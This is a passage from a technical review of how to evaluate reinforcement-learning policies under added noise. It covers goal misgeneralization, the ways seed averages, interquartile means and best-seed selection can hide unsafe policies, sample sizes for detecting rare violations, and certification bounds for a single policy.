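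During training, running to the right and going for the coin earned the same reward, so nothing in the reward favoured the intended goal. Doubling the noise would not reveal which goal an agent had learned, because any agent that reaches the end of the level collects the coin as long as it stays there. The return gap would measure only how well the agent copes with noise on the way. If the coin were then moved, an agent that had learned to run right would run past it, and would do so more reliably if its return gap was small.

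In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why rare examples are not always enough. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and the coin is somewhere unusual in 1% of levels. An agent that always ignores the coin loses at most 0.01 in average return, so training that stops slightly short of the optimum may never correct the mistake.

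Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting an adversary choose the training levels where the policy's regret, its shortfall from the best return, is largest. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret in the levels that expose it, so it trains on those levels more. They prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its return after deployment is within ε of the best, provided that the adversary could have chosen the deployment levels.

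They tested the idea in three maze games. Ordinary training on random levels taught the agent the wrong goal until the revealing levels made up about 10% of the training set in two games and about 1% in the third. In one of the two games that needed 10%, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. In the other, where a mouse collects keys to open chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. It used the highest return its own agent had achieved as its estimate of the best possible return, and that estimate was too low in the levels that mattered most.

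### Evidence that robustness carries over

There is also evidence that robustness to one change can help with another. When Zhao and colleagues trained PPO with physical properties, such as a robot's mass, that varied between episodes, the policies often became more robust to noise in observations, actions and the environment. For the HalfCheetah robot, training with observation noise also helped against action noise and altered physics.

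The benefit was not consistent. On Walker2d, policies trained with varied physics had an average return of 2,985 when tested with the same amount of variation, compared with 3,229 for policies trained without it. These experiments also compare policies trained in different ways, so they don't show that, among policies with the same training, those with the smallest gap under doubled noise will perform best with a heavier load. To find out, a researcher would have to test the same policies under both conditions and correlate the results, as we did above with the robot-hand tasks.

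Eysenbach and Levine (2022), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove more generally that training with an entropy bonus produces policies that are robust to certain changes in dynamics and rewards. The training objective provides a lower bound on the worst return within a defined set of changes. The experiments from *Viability of Future Actions* discussed earlier fit this result, as do most of Zhao and colleagues' results with the bonus.

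The proof applies only to changes inside that set, so someone who expects a heavier load has to check that the set includes it. The proof also depends on the training method, so a policy trained in some other way has no such guarantee, even if it scores well under doubled noise.

### From simulation to real machines

No published study appears to have compared how policies score under doubled noise in simulation with how they perform on real hardware. Zhao and colleagues cite the gap between simulation and reality as a reason to study robustness, but they tested only in simulation. Mallak and Maalouf also tested only in simulation, and they call for tests in real driving.

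Wibowo and colleagues describe an experiment by Shakerimov, Alizadeh and Varol (2023), who trained policies in simulation and tested them on a real rotary pendulum carrying a weight that the simulator did not include. The experiment measured how well the policies transferred to hardware under a steady change in load, but not whether a noise test could have predicted the outcome.

A direct comparison would run a group of policies with clearly different doubled-noise scores on the same machine. If the policies with the smallest gaps in simulation also lost the least performance on the machine, the test would have some predictive value, at least for that machine. To be worth running, the test would also have to be a better predictor than the policies' ordinary returns in simulation.

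## What an average over training seeds hides

Most of the results so far are averages over both episodes and training seeds. Each return that Zhao and colleagues reported for the walking robot, for example, combines the episodes of 12 policies. Such an average describes the training method rather than a single policy that an engineer could install in a robot, and it may not be close to the average return of any of the policies.

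In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a low-cost physical robot arm learned from demonstrations to grasp a ball. Its scores varied between two tests of the same saved policy and between policies trained with different seeds. With a method called Diffusion Policy, the arm reached the ball in 7 of 10 episodes with one seed and in 2 of 20 with another.

### Averaging over the episodes of one policy

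*Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2024) gives the example of two breakfast-cooking robots. One makes a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the other 15%. The other makes a slightly plainer breakfast every day. Their average returns are equal, but most people would prefer the second robot.

Flageat and colleagues propose scoring a policy by

average return − α · spread,

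where the user chooses α according to how much consistency matters. They measure the spread by the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance between an episode's return and the policy's median return. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had noise in its actions. Policies trained with SAC, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, had an average return of 6,752 and a MAD of 119. Policies trained with evolution strategies, which improve a network by trying random changes to its weights, had a return of 4,349 and a MAD of 0.87. The SAC policies therefore score higher only if α is below about 20. The noise was the same in training and testing, but a tester could calculate the same score at doubled noise.

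The MAD does not detect the burnt eggs, however. If all the good breakfasts earn the same return, more than half of the first robot's episodes are at its median, so its MAD is zero. The two robots then have equal scores for every α. The interquartile range, which Flageat and colleagues suggest as an alternative, is also zero because fewer than a quarter of the breakfasts are burnt. They chose these measures because a few unusual episodes hardly affect them, but here the unusual episodes are the ones a measure needs to detect.

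Measuring the worst episodes avoids this. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, average the safety cost of the worst 10% of episodes. If a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in the other 10, its average cost is 10, within a budget of 25, but the worst 10 episodes average 100. They found a similar pattern in a task where a simulated robot drives to goals past hazards. Policies trained with CPO had an average cost of 19, within the budget of 25, but the worst 10% of episodes averaged 139.

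### Two methods with the same mean

Averaging over seeds can hide even more. Suppose that, at doubled noise, five policies from method A have violation rates of 1%, 1%, 1%, 1% and 46%, while all five from method B have 10%. Both methods average 10%, so the average doesn't show that one of method A's policies has a far higher violation rate than the others.

| Summary | Method A | Method B | Question it answers |
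|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10% | 10% | How often will violations occur if every policy goes into use? |
| Interquartile mean | 1% | 10% | What does a typical training run produce? |
| Worst seed | 46% | 10% | How bad was the worst policy? |
| Policies within a 5% limit | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | How often does training produce an acceptable policy? |

Which method is better depends on how the trained policies will be used. A company that needs one policy with a violation rate of at most 5% should use method A, test each policy at doubled noise and keep one that passes. Method B would probably never produce such a policy. But if the company has to use the first policy it trains without testing it, and could tolerate a rate of 10% but not 46%, method B is safer. If it uses all five policies equally, the expected number of violations is the same for both methods.

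Pooling the episodes hides how the violations are spread across policies. If each policy runs for 100 episodes, each method produces 500 episodes with 50 violations. Those 500 outcomes alone can't show that 46 of method A's violations came from one policy, so the tester has to record which policy produced each episode.

CVaR-CPO's results on IcyLake, described earlier, are a milder case, since the average met the limit but many training runs did not.

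Violation rates can differ greatly between seeds even without added noise. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained simulated cars with PPO-Lagrangian and tested each policy for 50 episodes. At medium difficulty, the five policies had violation rates of 42%, 44%, 32%, 8% and 38%. At the hardest setting, the rates of ten policies ranged from 16% to 72%.

### The interquartile mean and later alternatives

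Much of current practice comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021). At the time, researchers typically trained 3 to 10 policies per task and compared algorithms by their mean or median score across tasks. Agarwal and colleagues trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from these runs to imitate typical studies. The median score varied so much between samples that a typical study could easily rank two algorithms in the wrong order.

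They also objected that a few games with extreme scores can dominate the mean, while the median stays the same even if the scores on nearly half the games fall to zero. They recommended the interquartile mean, which pools the runs from all tasks, discards the highest and lowest quarters, and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to extreme scores than the mean and can detect an improvement with fewer runs than the median needs.

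Their other main recommendation was the performance profile, a curve that gives the share of runs with a score above each threshold τ. For M tasks with N runs each, it is

F(τ) = (1/MN) · Σₘ Σₙ 1[xₘₙ > τ],

where xₘₙ is the score of run n on task m, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Unlike the interquartile mean, a profile includes every run. Applied to the violation rates in the five-seed example, it shows that 20% of method A's policies and all of method B's exceed 5%. At a threshold of 15%, the shares are 20% and zero. Readers can therefore apply their own safety limit.

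Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many studies report a confidence interval for the interquartile mean, which narrows as researchers add runs, even if the runs still differ just as much. They trained PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 tasks. On a task where a pendulum has to swing up and balance, 30% of the PPO runs failed, but the usual band of one standard deviation around the mean did not include the failed runs' scores.

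Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, divided by the task's full range of scores. This keeps far more of the bad runs than the interquartile mean, though it can still miss a failure that happens in fewer than one run in twenty. They also suggest plotting the learning curves of individual runs. With only five seeds, listing all five results is simpler.

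### Why discarding extremes suits return better than safety

Discarding extreme returns makes sense when researchers want to know which algorithm usually learns better, because one lucky run should not decide the comparison. A run that learned nothing wastes computing time, but its low return usually makes the failure obvious, so nobody would deploy the policy.

A dangerous policy can earn a high return and go into use, and then all its violations matter. In the five-seed example, the interquartile mean leaves out the policy that commits 92% of method A's violations.

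The interquartile mean can also discard an unusually safe policy. For the five medium-difficulty driving policies, it is about 37%, while the mean is 33%, because it leaves out the policy with a rate of 8%. When it pools runs from several tasks, it can leave out an entire task. If an algorithm fails on one of four tasks with equal numbers of runs, every run on that task may fall in the lowest quarter, which the interquartile mean drops.

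### How doubled noise can widen the spread

Policies that look equally safe in the nominal environment may have different margins. In the earlier example of a robot beside a wall, suppose one training seed leads to a margin of 4.5 standard deviations and another to a margin of 6. At the original noise level, both policies touch the wall in fewer than 0.04% of 100-step episodes, so a test of 1,000 episodes would probably show no difference. At doubled noise, the first policy touches the wall in 71% of episodes and the second in 13%. Training does little to remove this difference, because contact is so rare at the original noise level that it hardly affects the reward.

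Doubling the noise can also narrow the spread between policies. At the original noise level, a policy with a margin of 2 standard deviations touches the wall in 90% of episodes, and one with a margin of 3 touches it in 13%. At doubled noise, both touch it in nearly all episodes.

Image classifiers show a similar pattern. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the seed. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao then used a program to try to prove, for each of 100 test images, that no small change to the image could alter the network's classification. The table gives the share of images for which the proof succeeded.

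| Largest change allowed per pixel | Mean share proved robust | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The spread was widest when the average network passed the test on about half the images, and narrower when it passed or failed on most of them. These tests used worst-case changes to images rather than random noise in an environment, but differences in margin would explain both patterns.

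A broader study, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), compared models that had nearly the same test performance and usually differed only in their seeds. According to a summary in *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), their results varied much more in stress tests, sometimes by a factor of ten. The tests included pixelated photographs and medical images from a different type of camera. The 2020 study also found that results on different stress tests were often weakly correlated, so the seed that performs best under one change may not do so under another.

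Policies that seem alike may react differently to noise because they differ in how well they recover from mistakes. With both Diffusion Policy seeds, the robot arm usually missed the ball on its first attempt. It closed on the ball first time in 2 of 10 episodes with one seed and 1 of 20 with the other. Only one policy usually recovered and reached the ball later. More noise should cause more mistakes, so this difference in recovery would matter more.

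None of the noise experiments described earlier lists each seed's return and violation rate at both noise levels. The wider spread under doubled noise is therefore a prediction for reinforcement learning policies, based on these calculations and related results.

### Choosing the best seed

Researchers sometimes train several policies and report only the best. Hajizadeh, Pourrafi Arabani and colleagues (2026) did this in *OASIS* for a robot navigation system that combines a learned policy with a conventional controller. They trained three policies for OASIS and three for each of two variants, then used the best policy of each in their main comparison, which covered five scenarios, including one with extra sensing and motion noise.

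The reported 77.4% success rate for OASIS on those five scenarios comes from its best seed. The mean of its three seeds is 76.5%. Reporting the best seed instead of the mean made little difference, because the seeds were within 1.6 points of each other and OASIS beat both variants on every seed.

The effect would be much larger for the driving policies. The ten PPO-Lagrangian policies at the hardest setting had an average violation rate of 39.2%. A researcher who trained only three of them, chosen at random, and reported the safest would on average report 27.5%. This apparent improvement of nearly 12 points, due to selection alone, is almost as large as the 13-point improvement that Tetteh and Fleming measured for their new training method. Agarwal and colleagues warn against comparing one algorithm's best run with another's average.

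Choosing a seed is reasonable when the goal is to deploy a single policy. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies from different seeds learned different ways to insert a peg into a hole. Some turned the peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again, which worked in simulation but was prone to fail on a real robot. The researchers added noise to each policy's actions and kept the one with the highest success rate.

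They report that success under noise correlated well with performance on the real robot. They give no scores for individual seeds, and their test did not double a training noise level. The correlation is still useful evidence that a noise test in simulation can help predict results on hardware.

If researchers score a policy on the same episodes they used to choose it, the score is likely to be too high, because part of the policy's lead may be luck. Running it on new episodes removes this bias. Le and Cao split their test images in half to check whether the most robust networks on one half stayed ahead on the other. The correlation between the halves was above 0.96 for handwritten digits, but as low as 0.31 for images of frost on Mars, where the best seed on one half was often not the best on the other.

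New episodes give a fair score for the chosen policy, but not for the method that produced it. To score a method such as "train three policies and keep the best", the researcher has to repeat the whole procedure several times and average the results. The selection criterion also matters, since the policies with the highest training returns may not be the most robust, as the earlier results for PPO variants suggest.

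Leaving out failed runs is another form of selection. Without its worst seed, method A's average violation rate falls from 10% to 1%. A power cut is a good reason to repeat a run, but when a policy never learns the task, that failure is part of the method's performance. The cause of a failure is not always clear, so a study should list the runs it left out and show how they would have changed the results.

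Tetteh and Fleming do this for a car-racing task. One run of one training method ended early and saved only its untrained initial policy. They excluded that run and report that including it would have raised the average training cost from 37.6 to 40.7.

### Reporting return and violations together

Even if a study includes every seed, separate averages for return and violations do not show whether the same policies do well on both. This invented example has two methods with four policies each:

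| Seed | Method C: return | Method C: violations | Method D: return | Method D: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 100 | 0% |
| 2 | 100 | 20% | 100 | 0% |
| 3 | 20 | 0% | 20 | 20% |
| 4 | 20 | 0% | 20 | 20% |
| Mean | 60 | 10% | 60 | 10% |

Method D produces two policies that are both safe and effective, while method C produces none. The averages are identical.

In the driving experiment, Tetteh and Fleming tested a reward bonus based on CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text description. At the hardest setting, the bonus lowered the average violation rate from 39.2% to 26.0% and raised the average return from −653 to −468, so it seemed to improve both safety and driving.

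In 28.6% of the episodes with the bonus, compared with 5.2% without it, the car had no safety cost and a return below 20, which suggests that it barely moved. With the bonus, these episodes came mainly from two of the ten seeds. Returns were higher where costs were lower, with a correlation of −0.995 across all 36 policies in the driving experiments, so a car that barely moves can improve both averages. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from two policies that had learned to do very little.

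A report on a doubled-noise test could include a table with one row per seed, showing the return, violation rate and task failure rate at both noise levels. Readers could then calculate each policy's return gap and violation gap. If the average violation gap is near zero, they could also see whether no policy changed much or whether some became more dangerous while others became safer.

### Why averages are still useful

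A single seed is a poor basis for comparing methods. At medium difficulty in the driving experiment, seed 789 gave a violation rate of 8% without the CLIP bonus and 46% with it. A researcher who used only that seed would conclude that the bonus was dangerous. With seed 456, the rate fell from 32% to 20%, which would suggest that the bonus made driving safer. Over all five seeds, the averages were 33% without the bonus and 36% with it, too close to establish a difference.

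Such a comparison is unreliable even if both methods use the same seed. The bonus changes what the policy learns, which changes the situations the car gets into, so the two training runs soon have little in common.

Averages over several seeds are more stable, but they still vary. Tetteh and Fleming had a second set of policies, trained separately with the same effective settings. Each set contained three to ten policies at each difficulty level. The two sets' average violation rates differed by 8 points at the easiest level, 9 at the medium level and 11 at the hardest.

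## How many runs and episodes a reliable gap needs

Two sets of policies trained in the same way can differ by 10 points, so a tester needs to know how large a gap must be before chance is an unlikely explanation. That size depends on the number of episodes for a claim about one finished policy, and mainly on the number of policies for a claim about a training method.

### The standard error of a gap

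The standard error of an average is how far it typically is from the average that unlimited data would give. If the returns of n policies have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of their average is s/√n, so halving it takes four times as many policies.

If a separate group of n policies produced each of the two averages in a return gap, their errors are independent and the variances add up:

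SE = √( (s₁² + s₂²) / n ),

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations at the original and the doubled noise level. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the gap. With few policies it has to extend further, because the standard deviations are then uncertain too.

When Zhao and colleagues doubled the action noise for their walking robot, the average return fell from 3,044 ± 526 to 1,952 ± 487, a gap of 1,092 points. They don't explain what the ± stands for. If it is the standard deviation across the 12 policies, the gap has a standard error of 207 and a 95% interval of about 660 to 1,520 points, so the true gap is very unlikely to be zero.

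The paper's significance tests support reading its ± values as standard deviations. Zhao and colleagues concluded from a t-test at the 5% level that training with observation noise improved the return at a noise level of 0.2. The p-value for that comparison is about 0.04 if the ± values are standard deviations across 12 policies, but above 0.5 if they are standard errors.

With three policies and the same spread, the interval for the action-noise gap would be about ±1,150 and would include zero, so a drop of more than a third in the robot's return would not be statistically significant.

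### Testing the same policies twice

In a doubled-noise test, the same policies usually face both noise levels, so the errors in the two averages are not independent. If a policy that is unusually good at one level also tends to be good at the other, subtracting its two returns removes some of the variation between policies. The formula then needs a covariance term:

SE = √( (s₁² + s₂² − 2·r·s₁·s₂) / n ),

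where r is the correlation, across policies, between the returns at the two noise levels. A tester can get the same result by calculating each policy's own gap and dividing the standard deviation of those gaps by √n.

Zhao and colleagues do not list the returns of individual policies, so r is unknown. The table shows how much r matters for their gap of 1,092 points.

| Calculation | 95% interval, 12 policies | 95% interval, 3 policies |
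|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | ±430 | ±1,150 |
| Same policies, r = 0 | ±455 | ±1,780 |
| Same policies, r = 0.5 | ±320 | ±1,260 |
| Same policies, r = 0.8 | ±205 | ±800 |

A moderate correlation makes the interval much narrower with 12 policies, but with three, a correlation of 0.5 does not make up for estimating the spread from only three gaps. The correlation can also be negative, for example if the policies that fit the original noise level best lose the most when the noise doubles. The formula for separate groups would then understate the gap's uncertainty.

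### More policies or more episodes

The standard deviation between policies includes some variation between episodes, because each policy's return is itself an average over a limited number of them. Write B for the variance of the policies' true average returns and W for the variance between episodes of the same policy. With n policies and m episodes each, the variance of the overall average is

B/n + W/(n·m).

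More episodes shrink only the second term. If both standard deviations are 500 points and a tester runs 12 policies for 20 episodes each, the standard error is 148 points. Ten times as many episodes would lower it only to 145, while twice as many policies would lower it to 105. Testing takes little compute, which may be why studies often have many episodes but few seeds.

### Rare violations

A safe policy may show no violations in a short test. If its true violation rate is p, the probability of seeing none in m independent episodes is (1 − p)ᵐ. For 100 episodes, this probability falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so seeing no violations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. In general, this upper limit is about 3/m.

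Detecting an increase is harder. Suppose doubling the noise raises a policy's violation rate from 1% to 2%, and a tester runs 100 episodes at each level. In 39% of such tests, the policy would have no more violations at doubled noise than at the original level.

For a test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning that it detects a real increase four times out of five, the number of episodes per noise level is roughly

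m = 7.85 · [V₁(1 − V₁) + V₂(1 − V₂)] / (V₂ − V₁)²,

where V₁ and V₂ are the two violation rates.

| Violation rate, original noise | Violation rate, doubled noise | Episodes per noise level |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 1% | 10% | 100 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

A steep rise in the violation rate is easy to detect even when the rate starts low. But if a rare violation only becomes twice as common, detecting the change takes thousands of episodes, far more than the 20 per policy that some studies use.

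### Many episodes from few policies

The numbers in the table apply to independent episodes from one policy. If a tester pools episodes from several policies to draw a conclusion about the training method, the episodes are not independent, because those from the same policy tend to resemble each other. The intra-seed correlation ρ measures this resemblance. It is 0 if every policy has the same violation rate and 1 if each policy either always or never commits a violation. With n policies and m episodes each, the pooled episodes are worth

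n·m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent ones.

If five policies are each tested for 100 episodes, and episodes from the same policy have a correlation of 0.1, the 500 episodes give as much information as about 46 independent ones. Running more episodes per policy hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent episodes can't exceed the number of policies divided by the correlation, which is 50 here. Splitting the same 500 episodes among fifty policies would raise the equivalent number to 263. Testing each policy at both noise levels cancels some of the variation between policies, so the loss of information can be smaller for a gap than for a single violation rate.

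A correlation of 0.1 is close to the values found in practice. The violation rates that Tetteh and Fleming list for each of their driving policies imply correlations between about 0.02 and 0.08, depending on the method and the difficulty level. For the ten PPO-Lagrangian policies at the hardest setting, the correlation is 0.075, so their 500 test episodes give as much information as about 107 independent episodes.

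### How much results vary between repetitions

Tetteh and Fleming meant their second set of driving policies to test a new calibration of the CLIP reward bonus, but the runs accidentally used the original settings. Besides violations, the study counted "catastrophes", episodes with a cost of more than four times the budget. The table gives the share of catastrophes in each set.

| Difficulty | First set | Second set | Difference | p-value |
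|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32.7% (3 policies) | 25.2% (5 policies) | 7.5 points | 0.54 |
| Medium | 28.0% (5 policies) | 21.2% (5 policies) | 6.8 points | 0.43 |
| Hard | 19.4% (10 policies) | 27.6% (5 policies) | 8.2 points | 0.29 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The catastrophe rates of individual policies had a standard deviation of 12 to 13 points, so differences of this size are normal for such small groups. Four seeds at the hardest setting appear in both sets, and their average catastrophe rates differed by 11.5 points between the sets, so reusing a seed did not reproduce the same policy.

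The main safety improvement in the study, a drop in catastrophes from 31.6% to 19.4% at the hardest setting, is only slightly larger than these differences. Combining the two sets would reduce the improvement from 12.2 to 9.5 percentage points.

A similar spread would make small violation gaps hard to detect. If violation rates had a standard deviation of 13 points across policies at both noise levels, a test with 80% power to detect a 5-point gap would need about 106 policies per level, with different policies at each level. If the same policies were tested at both levels and their rates had a correlation of 0.8, just over 20 policies would be enough.

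Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) compared averages over three and six seeds in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, O3SRL, learns a policy from recorded data without further trial and error. They tested it on eight simulated robot tasks, with 20 episodes per policy, and divided the safety costs by the allowed limit, so a value above 1 exceeds the limit. Most averages changed little when they used six seeds instead of three, and the average cost stayed below 1 on all eight tasks.

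With three seeds, the cost in a task called *DroneRun* was 0.68 ± 1.18 (mean ± standard deviation). Because costs cannot be negative, two of the three policies must have had a cost of almost zero and the third a cost of about 2, twice the permitted amount. The method therefore met the limit only on average. With six seeds, the cost was 0.74 ± 0.67. The 95% interval for the mean then runs from about 0.04 to 1.44, so even six seeds are too few to show that the method's average cost is within the limit.

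In *DroneCircle*, the average cost was 0.23 with three seeds and 0.02 with six. Chemingui and colleagues describe the six as the original three plus three new ones. But even if the new seeds all had zero cost, the six-seed average would be about 0.11, so at least some of the original results must have changed.

### Reusing the same noise

A tester can make a comparison more precise without more policies or episodes by using the same random draws in both environments, a technique called common random numbers. For Gaussian noise, the simulator draws a standard normal number z at each step and applies σz in the nominal environment and 2σz in the doubled-noise one. For slips on the cliff grid, it draws a number between 0 and 1, and the agent slips if the number is below 0.1 in the nominal environment or below 0.2 in the doubled-noise one. Every draw that causes a slip in the nominal environment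 then also causes one in the doubled-noise environment.

The earlier calculation for the route along the cliff's edge gave fall rates of 22.4% at the original noise and 40.1% at the doubled noise. With 100 episodes per noise level and independent draws, the standard error of the violation gap is 6.4 percentage points. Shared draws reduce it to 3.8 points, because a crossing that fails at the original noise also fails at the doubled noise. Independent draws would need almost three times as many episodes for the same precision.

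The benefit of sharing random draws can be much larger when the two sides of the comparison are nearly identical. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) estimates how much an agent's action helps against a simulated fire by replaying the same moment with and without the action. The variance of the estimate was 934 times larger when the two replays had independent fire draws than when they shared them. Independent draws also made 46.9% of the estimates negative, compared with none under shared draws.

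Shared draws help only if they make the two results vary together. *DC-Ada* (2026), a method for adapting teams of robots, uses them to compare a policy with a slightly changed version of itself, and the paper notes that they typically help while the two runs remain similar. If two policies walk differently, the same push may hit one robot in mid-stride and the other with both feet on the ground. If a simulator uses random numbers in order, one extra random event in one run also shifts every later draw in that run. Tying each draw to a time step or event avoids this.

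Reusing training seeds is less reliable than reusing test noise. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) points out that pairing helps only if outcomes with the same seed are positively correlated. In Tetteh and Fleming's driving experiment, the violation rates with and without the CLIP bonus had a correlation of −0.51 across the ten seeds at the hardest setting. The negative correlation may be due to chance, but pairing the seeds would have widened the interval for the difference. Tetteh and Fleming treated the two groups as independent.

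### Separating luck from the agent's own variation

How much of the variation in results comes from the noise draws is a question that Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, answered for a small language model. The model handled customer requests in a simulated office by calling software tools, and each call had a 25% chance of a fault, such as an error, an outage or outdated data. For each of 16 tasks, Sakib drew eight fault schedules and ran the agent eight times under each one. Differences between the schedules' average scores measure the luck of the environment, while differences between runs under the same schedule measure everything else. The luck share is

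λ = variance between schedules / total variance.

It was between 0.33 and 0.38 before training and between 0.44 and 0.53 after. The remainder reflects the model's own random choices as well as skill, and the same fault can ruin one run but not another.

When two runs share a schedule, the luck cancels in their difference, and the variance of that difference falls by a fraction λ, the luck share. But shared schedules make a plain average less precise. G runs under one schedule give only as much precision as G/(1 + (G − 1)λ) independent runs, the same formula as for episodes from one policy. With a luck share of 0.5, eight runs are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones. A tester should therefore share draws between policies and between noise levels, but use new draws for every episode.

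Sakib also tried shared schedules in training, where the algorithm compares several attempts at the same task. Agents trained this way succeeded in 66.8% of test episodes with faults, versus 61.8% for agents trained with independent schedules. The gaps in the three pairs of seeds were 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points, and a 95% interval based on these three values easily includes zero. The result also missed Sakib's main preregistered criterion, which concerned success throughout training. Shared schedules made the comparisons between attempts more precise, but the experiment does not establish that they produce better agents.

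### Resampling whole policies

The formulas above work best when results are roughly bell-shaped, which violation rates often are not. The bootstrap instead estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. It draws n policies at random from the n tested, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of the recalculated gaps form the confidence interval. Each draw of a policy must include all its episodes at both noise levels, because resampling individual episodes would ignore the differences between policies and make the interval too narrow.

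In the driving experiment, Tetteh and Fleming resampled policies and got an interval of 3.2 to 21.8 points for the 12.2-point drop in catastrophes. Treating all 1,000 episodes as independent would have given about 7 to 18 points.

The bootstrap cannot make up for having too few policies, because it only recombines existing results. At the easiest level, with three policies per method, the bootstrap interval for an 18.7-point increase in catastrophes excluded zero, but Tetteh and Fleming call the sample too small for an exact test. There are only 20 ways to divide six policies into two groups of three, so even the most extreme result has a one-sided p-value of 1/20, or 0.05.

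A similar limit applies to a paired gap. If doubling the noise had no effect, each policy's gap would be equally likely to be positive or negative. All the gaps would then have the same sign by chance in 1 of 16 tests with five policies and 1 of 32 with six, so a two-sided test of this kind needs at least six policies to reach the 5% level.

### Certifying one policy at many noise levels

To assess one finished policy, the CORE-RL procedure of GS and colleagues relies on episodes alone. It runs the policy for 10,000 independent episodes at each noise setting and counts the failures, which include both broken safety budgets and missed goals. It then calculates a Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the failure rate p at which a result as good as the observed one would have only a small probability δ. With k failures in N episodes, p solves

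Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(N, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʲ = δ,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j episodes out of N. Unlike the usual approximation with standard errors, this bound remains valid for very rare failures. The policy passes at a setting if the bound is at most 5%.

The closer a policy's failure rate is to the threshold, the more episodes the test needs. At 90% confidence, 45 episodes are enough if none of them fails. A policy with 10 failures needs 306 episodes to pass, and one with 100 failures, a rate of 4.4%, needs 2,275. GS and colleagues suggest adding episodes only while a pass still looks possible. That would save time, but the bound assumes that the number of episodes is fixed in advance, so a tester who checks after every batch and stops at the first pass will approve too many bad policies.

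Testing at several noise levels makes it more likely that at least one bound is too low. With nine independent tests at 90% confidence, that chance can reach 61%. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error among the tests, so each of the nine gets 10%/9, or about 1.1%. Each test then needs at least 88 failure-free episodes instead of 45.

In one example of the procedure, a TRPO-Lagrangian policy controlled a four-legged robot called *SafetyAnt* under bounded disturbances to its sensors and actions that were absent from training.

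| Limit on action disturbance | Limit on sensor disturbance | Observed failures | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.72% | 2.04% | Pass |
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 3.64% | 4.09% | Pass |
| 0.06 | 0.03 | 4.64% | 5.14% | Fail |
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 6.35% | 6.93% | Fail |

In the third row, the policy fails the test even though its observed failure rate is below 5%, because 10,000 episodes are too few to rule out a true rate slightly above 5%. Doubling both limits raises the failure rate by 4.6 percentage points, with an ordinary 95% interval of about ±0.5 points, so the increase is clear for this one policy.

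CORE-RL's guarantees for return are much weaker. They come from Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the range of returns the tester considers possible. On a navigation task, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy had an average return of 21.7 without noise, but its guaranteed minimum was −278. This implies an assumed range of about 20,000 points, so the bound is of little practical use.

If a policy passes at all nine settings, we can be at least 90% confident that its failure rate is no more than 5% at each of them. The certificate does not cover noise levels between or beyond those settings, or other policies trained with the same algorithm.
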